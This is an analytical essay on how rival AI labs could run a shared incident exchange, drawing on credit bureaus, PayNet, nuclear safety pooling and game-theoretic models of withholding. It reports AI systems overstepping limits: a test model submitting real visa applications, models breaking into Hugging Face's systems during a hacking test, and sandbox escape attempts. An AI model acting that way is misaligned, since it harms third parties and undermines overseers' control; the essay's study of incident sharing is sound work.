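# Designing an AI Incident Exchange Between Rival Labs: Lessons from Data Cooperatives Run by Competitors

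## What competitor-run data cooperatives are and what AI labs share today

In a data cooperative, competing firms contribute data to a common pool and draw on it, under rules they set or accept. Estate agents pool the homes they have for sale, lenders pool their borrowers' repayment records, and companies that run nuclear power stations pool reports of their own failures. Each firm would rather not share some of what it contributes, but it takes part because it expects to gain more than it loses.

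Labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, already share some safety information with one another. As far as the public record shows, they do not have an incident exchange, which is a data cooperative for sharing records of incidents and near misses and the lessons from them. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer or user had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, either because someone stopped it or by chance.

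*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts a case that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. In May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the department processed. Anthropic reported the episode to the government. If an incident exchange had existed, Anthropic would also have told its competitors, in enough detail for them to test for the same behaviour.

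A small example shows the difficulties of any such pool. Suppose the pubs in a town keep a shared record of trouble such as fights, thefts and forged banknotes. The pubs are the members, bound by the record's rules and entitled to read it. The operator is a retired landlord who collects their reports, checks them and sends out copies. Since the record is useful only while pubs contribute to it, they might adopt a rule of reciprocity, under which a member receives data only to the extent that it contributes comparable data. Without that rule, a pub could become a free rider, reading every entry and writing none.

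Reciprocity doesn't prevent withholding, a subtler form of free riding in which a member contributes some data but keeps back its most valuable or most damaging data. A pub may report every forged note but leave out the night its own doorman broke a customer's arm, because the other landlords would gossip and the licensing authority might hear of it. Nobody will catch this by counting entries, because the pub has still submitted many.

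### Three kinds of pool

American estate agents share listings through data cooperatives called multiple listing services. Brokers in an area enter the homes that sellers have hired them to sell, with each home's price, description and availability. Every participating broker can search the whole list and bring a buyer to a rival's property. Local associations of estate agents own and run many of these services.

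A credit bureau does the same for lending. Banks, card issuers and other lenders regularly send it records of who has borrowed, how much, and whether they are paying on time, and they check the combined file before they lend. Many credit bureaus, including Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, are commercial companies that sell the pooled data back to lenders and to other customers. They are not cooperatives in the legal sense, because their members do not own and control them, but they count as data cooperatives in the wider sense because competitors supply the data and accept common rules in order to use it.

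The industry safety body pools information that is more awkward for its members to share. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, the American companies that operated nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and they have paid for it since. Plants send it reports of equipment failures and operating mistakes, and its staff analyse them and send the lessons to the other plants. Of these precedents, it is the closest to an incident exchange because its members contribute evidence against themselves. This comparison excludes aviation's reporting systems, which are often cited in debates about AI.

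### Sharing, reporting and response

People often use one phrase for several different activities related to AI incidents. The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit through which leading labs work together on safety, has tried to distinguish them. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (12 May 2026) defines information sharing as the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, in several directions and usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting is a formal, one-way notice to a public authority that a particular event has occurred, usually required by a law or an order. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it in real time, mostly inside the lab concerned.

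An incident exchange is for sharing information about incidents, which is different from responding to them or reporting them. If a model breaks out of a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a lab tests it, engineers respond by cutting off its access, a lawyer reports the incident to a regulator, and a researcher shares what happened by explaining to counterparts at another lab how the model got out.

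The distinction matters for near misses. The Frontier Model Forum argues that many anomalies and near misses will fall below any sensible formal reporting threshold, and that voluntary sharing channels, like the one it runs, are generally better suited to finding and analysing them. It also warns that sharing quickly loses its value when participants fear a regulatory penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive loss. In slides of the same title, shown two days later at a workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, the Forum said that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting.

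### What the labs share now

That channel dates from March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a year of work with member firms' experts and lawyers to settle what rivals could exchange and what legal protection they needed. The Forum had started cautiously by briefing members on material that one of them was publishing anyway. It alerted researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (inputs that get round a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published its reports on malicious users. All six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) then signed a voluntary agreement open only to members.

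The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended functionality. The Forum's examples are jailbreaks, other adversarial inputs, and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material that a model learns from.
- Threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
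- Capabilities of concern, meaning abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, and model autonomy.

Members also agree to limits on how they use the information. The May brief lists nine permitted uses, including detecting threats, testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents, all limited to safety and security purposes. A lab may therefore use a rival's jailbreak to harden its own model, but not to help develop an ordinary product.

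The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update of 16 February 2026, gives the fullest account of what has been shared through the channel. It reports that members had shared information in the covered categories, and mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance and build test datasets for "dual-use" prompts, which are requests in biology or computer security that could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. The Forum planned to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other developers of advanced models. In May, the Forum said the exchange had led to concrete improvements at member firms, without naming any.

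According to press reports in April 2026, labs were also exchanging information about outsiders who copy models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In June, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, warned a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that distillation transfers the stronger model's abilities without its safeguards (Meserole, 2026, *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). He asked for clearer guidance on what firms may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

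Most of this information is about jailbreakers, hackers and copyists, who are outsiders targeting the labs. A lab that warns its rivals about a new jailbreak admits to a weakness, but the rivals usually share it, and the blame falls mainly on the attacker. Information about dangerous capabilities is different because it concerns the lab's own model. Even then, the lab only has to describe what a model could do, not what a model did while the lab was supposed to be in control of it.

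### What the public record leaves out

The Frontier Model Forum's page for news of the agreement, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists only three documents: the announcement, the progress update and the May brief. None of them mentions a duty to contribute. The brief refers to the "reciprocal character" of information sharing, meaning that participants generally both give and receive information. There is no public sign of a rule that makes access depend on contribution. The Forum also doesn't describe any penalty for members that take information without contributing any, or that use it in forbidden ways. The agreement itself may contain such terms, but outsiders have no way to tell.

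The Forum also has not published how many items its members have shared, how many members supplied them, or how many items led another lab to fix something. Meserole advised Congress to prefer meaningful signals to volume, which is a fair reason not to judge the channel by how much is shared. Even so, a rough count for each member would show whether one or two labs supply nearly everything. From what is public, the channel could be a thriving exchange or a mailing list to which only a few members contribute.

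The most important gap for an incident exchange is that no category covers a lab's own incidents. The visa applications, for example, fit none of the categories well. No attacker was involved, so the case was not a threat. Filling in a web form is hardly a dangerous capability, although the episode could, at a stretch, be filed under model autonomy. It could also be called a weakness that compromised the model's intended functionality, but all the Forum's examples under that heading are attempts to defeat safeguards from outside. Members may use what they learn from others in their own incident response plans, but they are not clearly expected to report incidents they have had.

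OpenAI acknowledges in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that in the summer of 2026, during an internal test of their hacking ability, its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Once the case was known, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed, according to Matias and Zhang's *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026). One lab's account evidently showed the rest of the industry where to look. The public learned of this and other recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the companies that rogue agents had breached, and the labs' own announcements, as the research institute GovAI notes in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The labs may also have warned one another privately, but they have published no evidence of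 it.

Labs could have a large number of incidents to share. The best-known figure comes from *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026), which reported on 26 September 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which models had taken steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The figure came from unnamed sources, not from the labs, and covered both internal tests and real-world events, including failed attempts. Most of the episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm, and some came from exercises designed to provoke misbehaviour. Many would count as near misses, and others would be too minor even for that category.

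Labs' testing methods make such totals easy to reach. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs of a test in which escape was the only way to finish the task. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, and a rival might learn all it needed from the first dozen. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how many records an exchange would need to handle, but it does show that the labs hold far more material than they have published and that someone would have to sort it before anyone else could use it.

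### Proposals since August 2026

The first proposal aimed at the missing category came from outside the Forum. On 4 August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations led by the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Under the draft principles described in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), SAFE would collect confidential reports of AI security incidents and near misses. Anyone affected would get prompt notice. Reviewers would then examine the whole system around the failure, including its safeguards, its monitoring and the people who ran it, and turn their findings into guidance and reusable tests. Governance would be independent so that no single vendor could control the findings.

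SAFE's subject matter is much closer to that of an incident exchange than the Forum's agreement is. Muncaster quotes a security specialist who expects near misses to be its most valuable content, because an agent that probes a boundary and fails never makes the news. But SAFE is a proposal, and its backers have invited the wider community to help write the rules. They want it to focus on learning and avoid blame and enforcement, which should make candour easier. This approach also leaves open what would happen to a company that read everyone else's failures and reported none of its own, and the published principles do not include a rule of reciprocity.

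On 15 September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Two senators had proposed a narrow antitrust waiver that would cover, among other things, information about loss of control over AI systems, but Lehane saw no need for one, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). His remarks did not indicate that the three labs were exchanging incident records.

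OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were discussing a standards body. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed the idea in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The idea met opposition at once. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian developer, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. By late September the body had a provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a target of launching by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the body's standards would govern pre-release testing, how labs report safety incidents, and the accreditation of independent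 auditors, but that its enforcement powers remained undefined.

A common standard for incident reports would help an exchange by making records easier to compare, but it would not create an exchange. The authority could collect every report itself, or direct labs to send them to a government, without any lab seeing another's reports. Membership was also unsettled. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese account of the plan, adds that Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to be in the first round of assessments. Meta already belongs to the Forum, so the new body could begin with a narrower membership than the Forum has.

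Governments have also acted, mostly to get labs to report to officials. Six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety with the White House on 29 September. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists xAI and Nvidia, which are not members of the Forum, and omits Amazon and Microsoft, which are. In October the White House's AI task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and, as Hoefer reports, put a senior defence official in charge of designing the disclosure process. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, took a different approach later that month, proposing a voluntary pilot for reporting AI failures and near misses across borders. Finland and Norway said that talks between experts would follow, with no timetable, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026).

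The latest step came on 6 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies in the White House accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor might well find incidents that a lab had missed or played down, but competitors won't learn about them unless the lab agrees to share them.

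## Check whether rivals gain enough from sharing

A lab considering a voluntary exchange must decide whether it is worth joining and, once inside, whether to share its own awkward records or only read everyone else's. A lab might gladly join and still have good reason to withhold its records. Economists have studied both decisions in lending, where rivals have pooled data voluntarily for decades, and in computer security.

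### What a pool adds to one lab's experience

Some kinds of incident are so rare that a single lab could go years without seeing one. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of six labs sees a certain kind 0.5 times a year on average. If the incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the number per year follows a Poisson distribution, and one lab's chance of seeing at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%. If all six labs share every record, the pool receives three a year on average, and the chance rises to 1 − e^(−3), or 95%. Sharing also cuts the average wait for a first example from two years to four months.

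The gain from sharing depends on how rare the incident is. If each lab saw five a year on average, it would almost certainly see at least one each year without the pool. If each saw one a century, the pool would raise a lab's yearly chance of learning about one from 1% to about 6%, so in most years members would still have no incident to study.

Incidents at different labs are probably not independent, because labs build similar models in similar ways. If a weakness is equally likely to affect all six labs or none, and causes one incident a year at each lab it affects, the average is still 0.5 per lab, but the chance that the pool records any incident can't exceed 50%. But shared weaknesses also make each record more useful, since the lab reading it probably has the same flaw.

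The example also assumes that labs notice their own incidents and report them all. The incidents elsewhere that came to light only after the Hugging Face breach suggest that labs may not notice their own. If the other five labs each reported only one incident in five, a member's chance of learning of at least one in a year would fall from 95% to 63%.

Some labs also gain more than others. Suppose one lab, with far more users and tests than the rest, averages two of these incidents a year and the other five average 0.2 each. The pool still receives three a year. Sharing raises a smaller lab's chance of learning about at least one incident in a year from 18% to 95%, but it raises the leading lab's chance only from 86% to 95%, even though that lab supplies two-thirds of the records.

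### Why lenders share despite the competition

Lenders face a similar imbalance. A bank that has lent to a local builder for years knows whether the builder pays on time, but its rivals don't. *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* (Pagano and Jappelli, 1993) models banks that know their local applicants but know nothing about applicants from elsewhere. Such a bank can't tell good newcomers from bad ones, so it must offer them the same terms, which attract bad risks most, a problem called adverse selection. If the banks exchange records, each can judge newcomers as well as it judges locals. But its rivals can then also identify its best customers and make them offers.

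Pagano and Jappelli expected lenders to share more information where borrowers move often, and less where lenders fear competition. They also expected the incentive to share to grow as more lenders took part. The 1991 draft of *Information Sharing in Credit Markets* reports widespread sharing in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, where households often moved, and very little in Belgium and Italy, where they seldom did. This fits the theory, although those countries differ in many other ways.

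Padilla and Pagano (1997), in *Endogenous Communication among Lenders and Entrepreneurial Incentives*, also considered how sharing information affects borrowers. If only one bank knows that a borrower is reliable, the borrower can't easily take its business elsewhere. The borrower expects the bank to exploit this later with high interest rates, so it puts less effort into its project and is more likely to default. A bank that commits to sharing gives up some future profit, but its borrowers work harder now and its current profits rise. Sharing can be profitable overall as long as the bank keeps some of its initial advantage in information.

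Sharing sharpens competition in some models but weakens it in others. *Role and Effects of Credit Information Sharing* (Jappelli and Pagano, 2005) describes a model by Gehrig and Stenbacka in which banks compete hard for new customers because they expect to profit from them later. Sharing reduces those later profits, so the banks compete less.

The first of these arguments applies easily to labs, since a lab shares what it knows in return for knowledge of failures it hasn't met. The argument about borrowers is harder to apply because an incident exchange has no borrowers. The nearest equivalent may be a lab's own staff, who might test more carefully if they knew that rivals would read about their failures, or might stop recording them.

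### How a voluntary pool grew: the PayNet study

The most detailed evidence on how such a pool forms comes from PayNet, an American credit bureau for loans and leases on equipment such as trucks, copiers and construction machinery. *How voluntary information sharing systems form* (Liberti, Sturgess and Sutherland, 2022) examines which lenders joined, when, and what happened to the others in the meantime. A 2021 working paper of the same title sets out the method and estimates.

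Before PayNet opened in 2001, lenders in this market regularly financed small firms without knowing whether those firms had kept up payments on similar equipment. Only about 3% of borrowers left their lender in a typical quarter. A lender could buy other lenders' files on a borrower from PayNet only if it shared all of its own files, past, present and future. PayNet collected the data directly from lenders' computers and expelled lenders that misreported. *The Economic Consequences of Borrower Information Sharing* (Sutherland, 2016) reports that the technical work of joining took between six weeks and a year.

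Because members had to hand over their old files, the researchers could see how each lender had behaved before it joined. They took a random sample of 20,000 borrowers, with more than 400,000 contracts dating from 1998 to 2014, and traced the 218 lenders behind those contracts. The lenders joined at different times between 2001 and 2014 and included eight of the ten largest in the market.

The researchers divided the business into markets, each covering one type of equipment in one of nine regions. In each market they measured the switch rate, the proportion of borrowers who left their lender in a given period. A low rate suggests that the existing lenders' private knowledge is keeping rivals out. For each lender, they averaged the rate across its home markets, where it already lent, and separately across the new markets it could plausibly enter. For a lender that financed trucks only in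 the Northeast, the new markets were trucks in other regions. They used a hazard model, a statistical method for explaining how long something takes to happen, to relate these averages to how long each lender took to join. They controlled for the year and for the lender's size, market share and specialisation.

Lenders joined sooner when they had little to protect in their home markets and needed help to expand. Those with a home switch rate one standard deviation above the average joined 29% sooner, or about 1.5 years against an average wait of 5.2. Those with a new-market switch rate one standard deviation higher joined 1.6 years later, presumably because they could enter those markets without the bureau's files. Large lenders joined earlier, while lenders with a big share of their home markets and those that specialised in a few types of equipment joined later. After joining, lenders entered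 20% more new markets a year than before.

The 23 lenders that joined in 2001 and 2002 took the biggest risk, because they revealed their files without knowing what they would get back. They were larger and more spread out than later members, and such lenders tend to rely more on statistical models than on private knowledge of their borrowers. They could therefore benefit from more data while giving up less of an advantage by sharing their own. Some also understood that the bureau would fail without them. Wells Fargo, one of the large banks in the market, said "somebody has to take a leap of faith".

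As the bureau grew, lenders that stayed out lost borrowers faster. If a haulage firm borrowed from two lenders and only one had joined, any member could check the firm's file, see that it paid on time and offer to replace either lender. Liberti and colleagues found that when another lender had shared a borrower's file, the borrower's chance of leaving a non-member in a given quarter rose by 0.7 percentage points, nearly 25% of the usual rate. When membership in a non-member's home markets doubled, the rate at which its borrowers left rose by 0.5 percentage points and its market share fell by about an eighth. The proportion of its contracts in arrears also rose by 0.5 points, which suggests that it was losing its better customers, though this estimate is less certain. Non-members joined sooner where more of their competitors had joined, especially if their borrowers were already leaving quickly.

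The bureau helped some borrowers at the expense of others. After a borrower's file was added to the bureau, the borrower's total credit grew by 3.2% more than that of comparable firms. Borrowers with good records gained 8.6%, while those that had been more than 30 days late with a payment lost 9.7%.

The study's main weakness is that its data include only lenders that eventually joined. Sutherland notes that many lenders declined to join, and that their decisions were not random. The study can therefore show what made future members join sooner, but not that competition leads every lender to join. Because lenders were not randomly assigned to join, the same change in a market might also have led some lenders to join and borrowers to leave other lenders. The researchers controlled for many such possibilities but could not rule them all out.

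The sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction. The effect on switching fell from 1.2 to 0.7 percentage points when the researchers controlled for how long each borrower had been with its lender. An earlier draft, *Economics of Voluntary Information Sharing* (2018), covered 207 lenders and reported that a borrower's credit grew by 11.8% after its file was shared, almost four times the later estimate.

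### Security information and the fear of leaks

Lenders share facts about their customers. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) models something closer to incident reporting, in which a firm tells an alliance of competitors about its own security breaches. In the model, two firms decide how much to spend on security and how much information to disclose, then set their prices. Disclosure is risky because the news may leak and drive customers away. The paper cites a security company that cut ties in 2003 with CERT, a government-sponsored centre for reporting vulnerabilities, after accusing it of passing the company's findings to potential competitors.

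In a model of two rival firms, each firm benefits when the other discloses weaknesses, because it spends less on finding the same ones and customers have more confidence in its products. Under these assumptions, both firms disclose something but neither discloses everything, and each discloses more when the other does. This result depends on one firm's disclosures increasing demand for the other's product. If they reduce it instead, the only symmetric outcome is that neither firm shares anything.

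Even in the favourable case, the firms share less than is best for society, because each ignores the benefit to its rival. If the alliance decided how much each firm shared, with the aim of maximising their joint profit, they would share more, but still too little, because the alliance would ignore part of the benefit to customers.

Gal-Or and Ghose also found that larger firms have more reason to share, because they spread the benefit over more sales. Leading labs may still not be keen to share, since a large firm doesn't necessarily have a lot to learn. Gal-Or and Ghose add, from a preliminary analysis, that a firm may share less if it is better than its rival at using shared information. The PayNet lenders divided in a similar way, with the biggest joining early and those with a strong hold on their local markets joining late.

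### When a member keeps sharing

Gal-Or and Ghose warned that firms might join a security alliance and then break their promise to share. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Using Private and Public Assessments in Security Information Sharing Agreements*, treated this as a prisoner's dilemma that many firms play repeatedly. In a single round, each firm does better by withholding, whatever the others do, but all of them do worse if they all withhold than if they all share. Naghizadeh and Liu proposed a rating system that shows imperfectly who is sharing, and showed that it can sustain cooperation if the firms are patient enough.

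A simpler, invented game shows what this requires. Each year, a lab in the exchange either shares its incident records or withholds them. Sharing lowers its payoff by c, which covers staff time and the expected damage from leaks, lawsuits and lost secrets. The other members' records are worth B to the lab. If the lab withholds, the operator detects this with probability d and then expels it permanently. The lab values a gain next year at s times the same gain today.

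An honest member earns B − c every year. Expulsion takes that away from next year onwards, a loss worth s/(1 − s) × (B − c) today. Withholding saves the lab c for certain but exposes it to that loss with probability d. The lab therefore shares if

c ≤ d × s/(1 − s) × (B − c).

With c = 3, B = 5 and s = 0.8, a lab loses 4 × 2 = 8 if expelled. It shares if 8d is at least 3, so the operator must catch withholding at least 37.5% of the time. A leading lab may learn less from the others, so suppose its B is only 3.5. It then loses 4 × 0.5 = 2 if expelled, which is less than the 3 it saves by withholding, so no detection rate is high enough to make it share. This lab would still gain 0.5 a year from an honest exchange, so it could join willingly even though it has no incentive to share.

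The answer depends on the assumptions. The table shows the lowest detection rate that keeps each lab sharing when one assumption changes and the others stay the same.

| What changes | Ordinary lab (B = 5) | Leading lab (B = 3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.5% | No rate is enough |
| Labs care less about the future (s = 0.6) | 100% | No rate is enough |
| The operator wrongly expels 5% of honest members each year | 50% | No rate is enough |
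| Labs outside still learn lessons worth 1 a year | 75% | No rate is enough |
| Sharing becomes cheaper (c = 2.1) | 18% | 37.5% |
| Being outside costs a lab 1 a year | 25% | 50% |

Impatience could be a serious problem in AI. A lab that expects the next two or three years to decide who leads the industry will care little about losing access to incident records after that.

Members may also be unwilling to expel a lab permanently, because they would lose its records, and a leading lab probably supplies the most. If they readmit an ordinary lab after one year, its penalty falls from 8 to 1.6, and it would gain by withholding even if it were certain to be caught. The game also assumes that a lab withholds either all of its incidents or none. A real lab could report most of them and withhold only the worst, which would spare it much of what it loses by reporting and be harder to detect.

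The leading lab shares only in the last two rows. An operator can't persuade it to share through closer monitoring alone. Either sharing has to become less burdensome, or staying out has to put the lab at a disadvantage, as it did for the lenders outside PayNet.

### Reports about attackers and reports about oneself

How much a lab loses by sharing varies greatly with the subject. Matias and Zhang report that University of Toronto researchers demonstrated in June 2026 that publicly available AI models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. A lab can warn its rivals about such a worm without embarrassment, and it loses little more by reporting a jailbreak. If the leading lab in the example loses 0.5 instead of 3 by sharing this kind of information, it will share as long as the operator catches about 4% of withholding. The labs' existing agreement, run by the Frontier Model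 Forum, mostly covers outside threats, which fits this pattern.

A lab risks much more by reporting its own failure. Customers may take the report as a sign of carelessness, and so may investors, who matter more to a lab that is about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, as Hoefer's article notes, the same month it disclosed the visa applications. A written account of what engineers knew and when could help someone suing the lab. To be useful, the report may also have to explain how the lab trains, tests and restrains its models, which its competitors would like to know for other reasons.

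These reports may also be the most valuable ones to receive, because nobody outside a lab can see what its models did in an internal test, whereas several labs can often observe the same attacker. Parekh (2026) wrote in September, in *AI: Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood*, that OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models for the second time since July. A rival's report would be very valuable if it could spare a lab one such pause. But the lab that wrote the report would bear the burden of sharing it, while the labs that read it would benefit.

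A lab has less to lose from sharing a failure that is already public. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed some of their incidents, so, like PayNet's early members, they may have less to protect. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also describes a joint exercise that year in which the two labs ran their own internal evaluations on each other's public models. This is encouraging, but letting a rival test a product already on sale is much easier than telling it about failures that aren't public.

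An exchange could also combine warnings about attackers and failure reports under one membership. Suppose the leading lab gains 3.5 a year from other members' warnings and loses 0.5 by supplying its own, while for failure reports it gains 3.5 and loses 3, as before. If it withholds either kind and the operator finds out, it loses access to both, which together were worth a net 3.5 a year, or 14 in total at the same discount. Withholding both would save it 3.5 a year, so a detection rate of 25% is enough to keep it sharing both. But the other members would have to be willing to cut a major lab off from warnings about attacks, which would leave its users less safe and lose the members the warnings it supplies.

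### Whether staying out would hurt a lab

PayNet's holdouts joined when members used the shared files to win the holdouts' customers. Labs can't use an incident record this way, because it doesn't identify customers worth approaching. It may help a member build a safer model, but buyers can't easily see the improvement. The Forum's limits on use also stop a member from using a rival's failure in sales material. Those limits make labs more willing to share, but they also remove the kind of pressure that helped PayNet grow.

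How much a lab gains from sharing depends largely on how customers respond to a failure. If an incident at one lab makes them wary of AI in general, every lab gains when its rivals avoid incidents. This is the favourable case in Gal-Or and Ghose's model, but labs outside the exchange gain as well, so the benefit gives them no reason to join. If customers move to another lab instead, each lab profits from its rivals' failures and has less reason to help prevent them. Both reactions are plausible, and a consumer choosing a chatbot may react differently from a bank choosing a supplier. Officials, at least, have treated the labs as a group. After Anthropic's admission, the White House demanded immediate disclosure from all AI developers.

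Outsiders can also learn a good deal without joining. GovAI notes that limited, voluntary investigations after some recent incidents, including the Hugging Face breach, identified concrete lessons for building safer systems. Any developer can use such lessons if labs publish them. Publishing benefits the public, but the more labs publish, the less a lab loses by staying out of a private exchange.

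Competition alone is therefore unlikely to bring in a reluctant lab. Large customers or insurers could add pressure by insisting on membership. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could do the same. But The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that they are setting it up without government oversight, so at first the only pressure on other labs might come from its founders and their customers. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, proposes a dedicated centre for sharing information about AI security and lists incentives to take part as a subject that still needs work. Before settling the rules of an exchange, its designers could ask each prospective member which customers, insurers or officials would object if it stayed out, and how much those objections would harm it.

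## Set what members must give in order to receive

A lab that joins an exchange needs to know exactly what it must contribute. British lenders that share data through consumer credit bureaus follow a detailed reciprocity rule, under which they see only the kinds of data they supply. American lenders largely decide for themselves what to send the bureaus, and on two occasions some have left out facts that would have helped rivals win their best customers.

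### How British lenders earn access

The British rule appears in the *Principles of Reciprocity* (2018), which trade bodies and credit bureaus maintain through the Steering Committee on Reciprocity (SCOR). Lenders "receive the same credit performance level data that they contribute", and they should contribute all the data they have at that level. A lender can therefore choose its level, but it isn't supposed to choose which borrowers to report.

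Lenders share data at two main levels. A default-only lender reports accounts where it considers its relationship with the borrower to have broken down. A full member also reports late payers and borrowers in good standing, usually every month. Card issuers can also share data about how customers use their cards, and an issuer that doesn't share this data can't see what other issuers share.

SCOR applies the rule to each line of business separately. For example, a lender might supply full data on its personal loans and credit cards but only default data on its mortgages. When a customer takes out a loan, that lender can use full data to decide whether to offer a credit card as well, but only default data to decide whether to offer a mortgage. The bureau normally filters the data, so the lender never receives what it isn't entitled to.

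New members can use the data before they have supplied any if they sign a contract to start supplying it within three months. If they miss the deadline, the bureau can restrict or suspend their access. A new mortgage lender may have no defaults to report that soon, so SCOR accepts the equivalent of a "nil" return. The lender must have sent acceptable test files and must report defaults as soon as they exist. A small lender that reports everything gets the same access as a large one.

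The *Principles* also limit how lenders can use the data. Lenders can use it to assess applications, manage existing accounts and investigate fraud, but not to find new customers. A lender may check a mailing list against the bureau's files to remove people in financial trouble, but not to pick out the most attractive prospects. In SCOR's example, a lender buys a list of people who said in a questionnaire that they held a particular rival's card. SCOR forbids checking this list against the files because anyone on it with no bad record is probably a good customer of the rival.

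Enforcement is mild. Lenders audit themselves, and their chief executives periodically confirm that they are complying. The bureaus' contracts should also let the bureaus audit lenders. If someone complains about a lender, SCOR's chair asks it for a written response within 28 days. If the complaint remains unresolved, it goes to a full meeting of SCOR. The next steps are a formal letter, which the lender has 14 days to answer, and then mediation. SCOR has no power to punish anyone. It asks the bureau to enforce its contract only if all of these steps fail, and enforcement can mean cutting off the lender's data.

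### How exceptions weakened the rule

SCOR's exceptions let lenders receive more than they give. A bank that keeps its customers' overdraft limits private can't see the individual limits that other banks report, but it can still use credit scores calculated from them. A bank can also use scores based on full data to manage current accounts before it supplies full data on its own accounts, if an executive signs a commitment to supply it. SCOR expects the bank to do so within five years. In 2004, SCOR gave a few firms up to five years to supply business-lending data that they owed in return for access they already had, and it later allowed firms that were behind to apply for an extension to March 2010.

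The duty to contribute "all" data also has a gap, because it covers only data that the lender itself considers accurate enough. A lender with poor or embarrassing records could use this as an excuse to withhold them.

Reciprocity also applies separately at each bureau. SCOR recommends that lenders supply all the main bureaus but doesn't require it, so a lender can remain in good standing at one while sending nothing to the others. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British lenders, found that this left large gaps in the data. According to the FCA's *Credit Information Market Study* (2026), a consultation paper on its reforms, coverage is high overall, but a significant volume of agreements is missing from at least one of the three large bureaus. Newer kinds of lender sometimes report to only one or two. A lender that consults a different bureau may then approve a loan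 without knowing about the applicant's other debts.

The FCA had already concluded in December 2023 that SCOR was the wrong body to fix such problems. The FCA's *Credit reporting*, a page about the group that designed SCOR's replacement, explains that SCOR was ineffective at driving change, representing a range of stakeholders, putting consumers' interests first and acting transparently. SCOR's own rules help explain these failings. The 2018 edition gave 20 of its 23 seats to trade bodies, three to the bureaus and none to consumer groups. Any change to the *Principles* needed the agreement of every trade body and every main bureau, so any one of them could block it.

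Reciprocity caused a different problem in lending to small businesses. The UK government's *CCDS Post Implementation Review 2024* (2024) explains that newer banks and other lenders needed the data underlying the credit bureaus' scores, as well as the scores themselves, to compete with established banks. SCOR's reciprocity guidelines governed access to that data. A newcomer with few borrowers can satisfy a rule that members receive the same level of data they contribute, but established banks gain little from its data and may prefer to share none of their own. A 2015 law required designated banks to share data on small businesses' current accounts, cards and loans.

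The reform of consumer credit data was still incomplete in 2026. SCOR's successor, the Credit Information Governance Body, had been set up, and in February the FCA expected it to be fully operational by the summer. The Interim Working Group that designed the new body reported that SCOR was still operating alongside it during the handover. The new body is still an industry body, and its executives call it "self-regulatory" in a welcome notice from UKRN, a network of British regulators.

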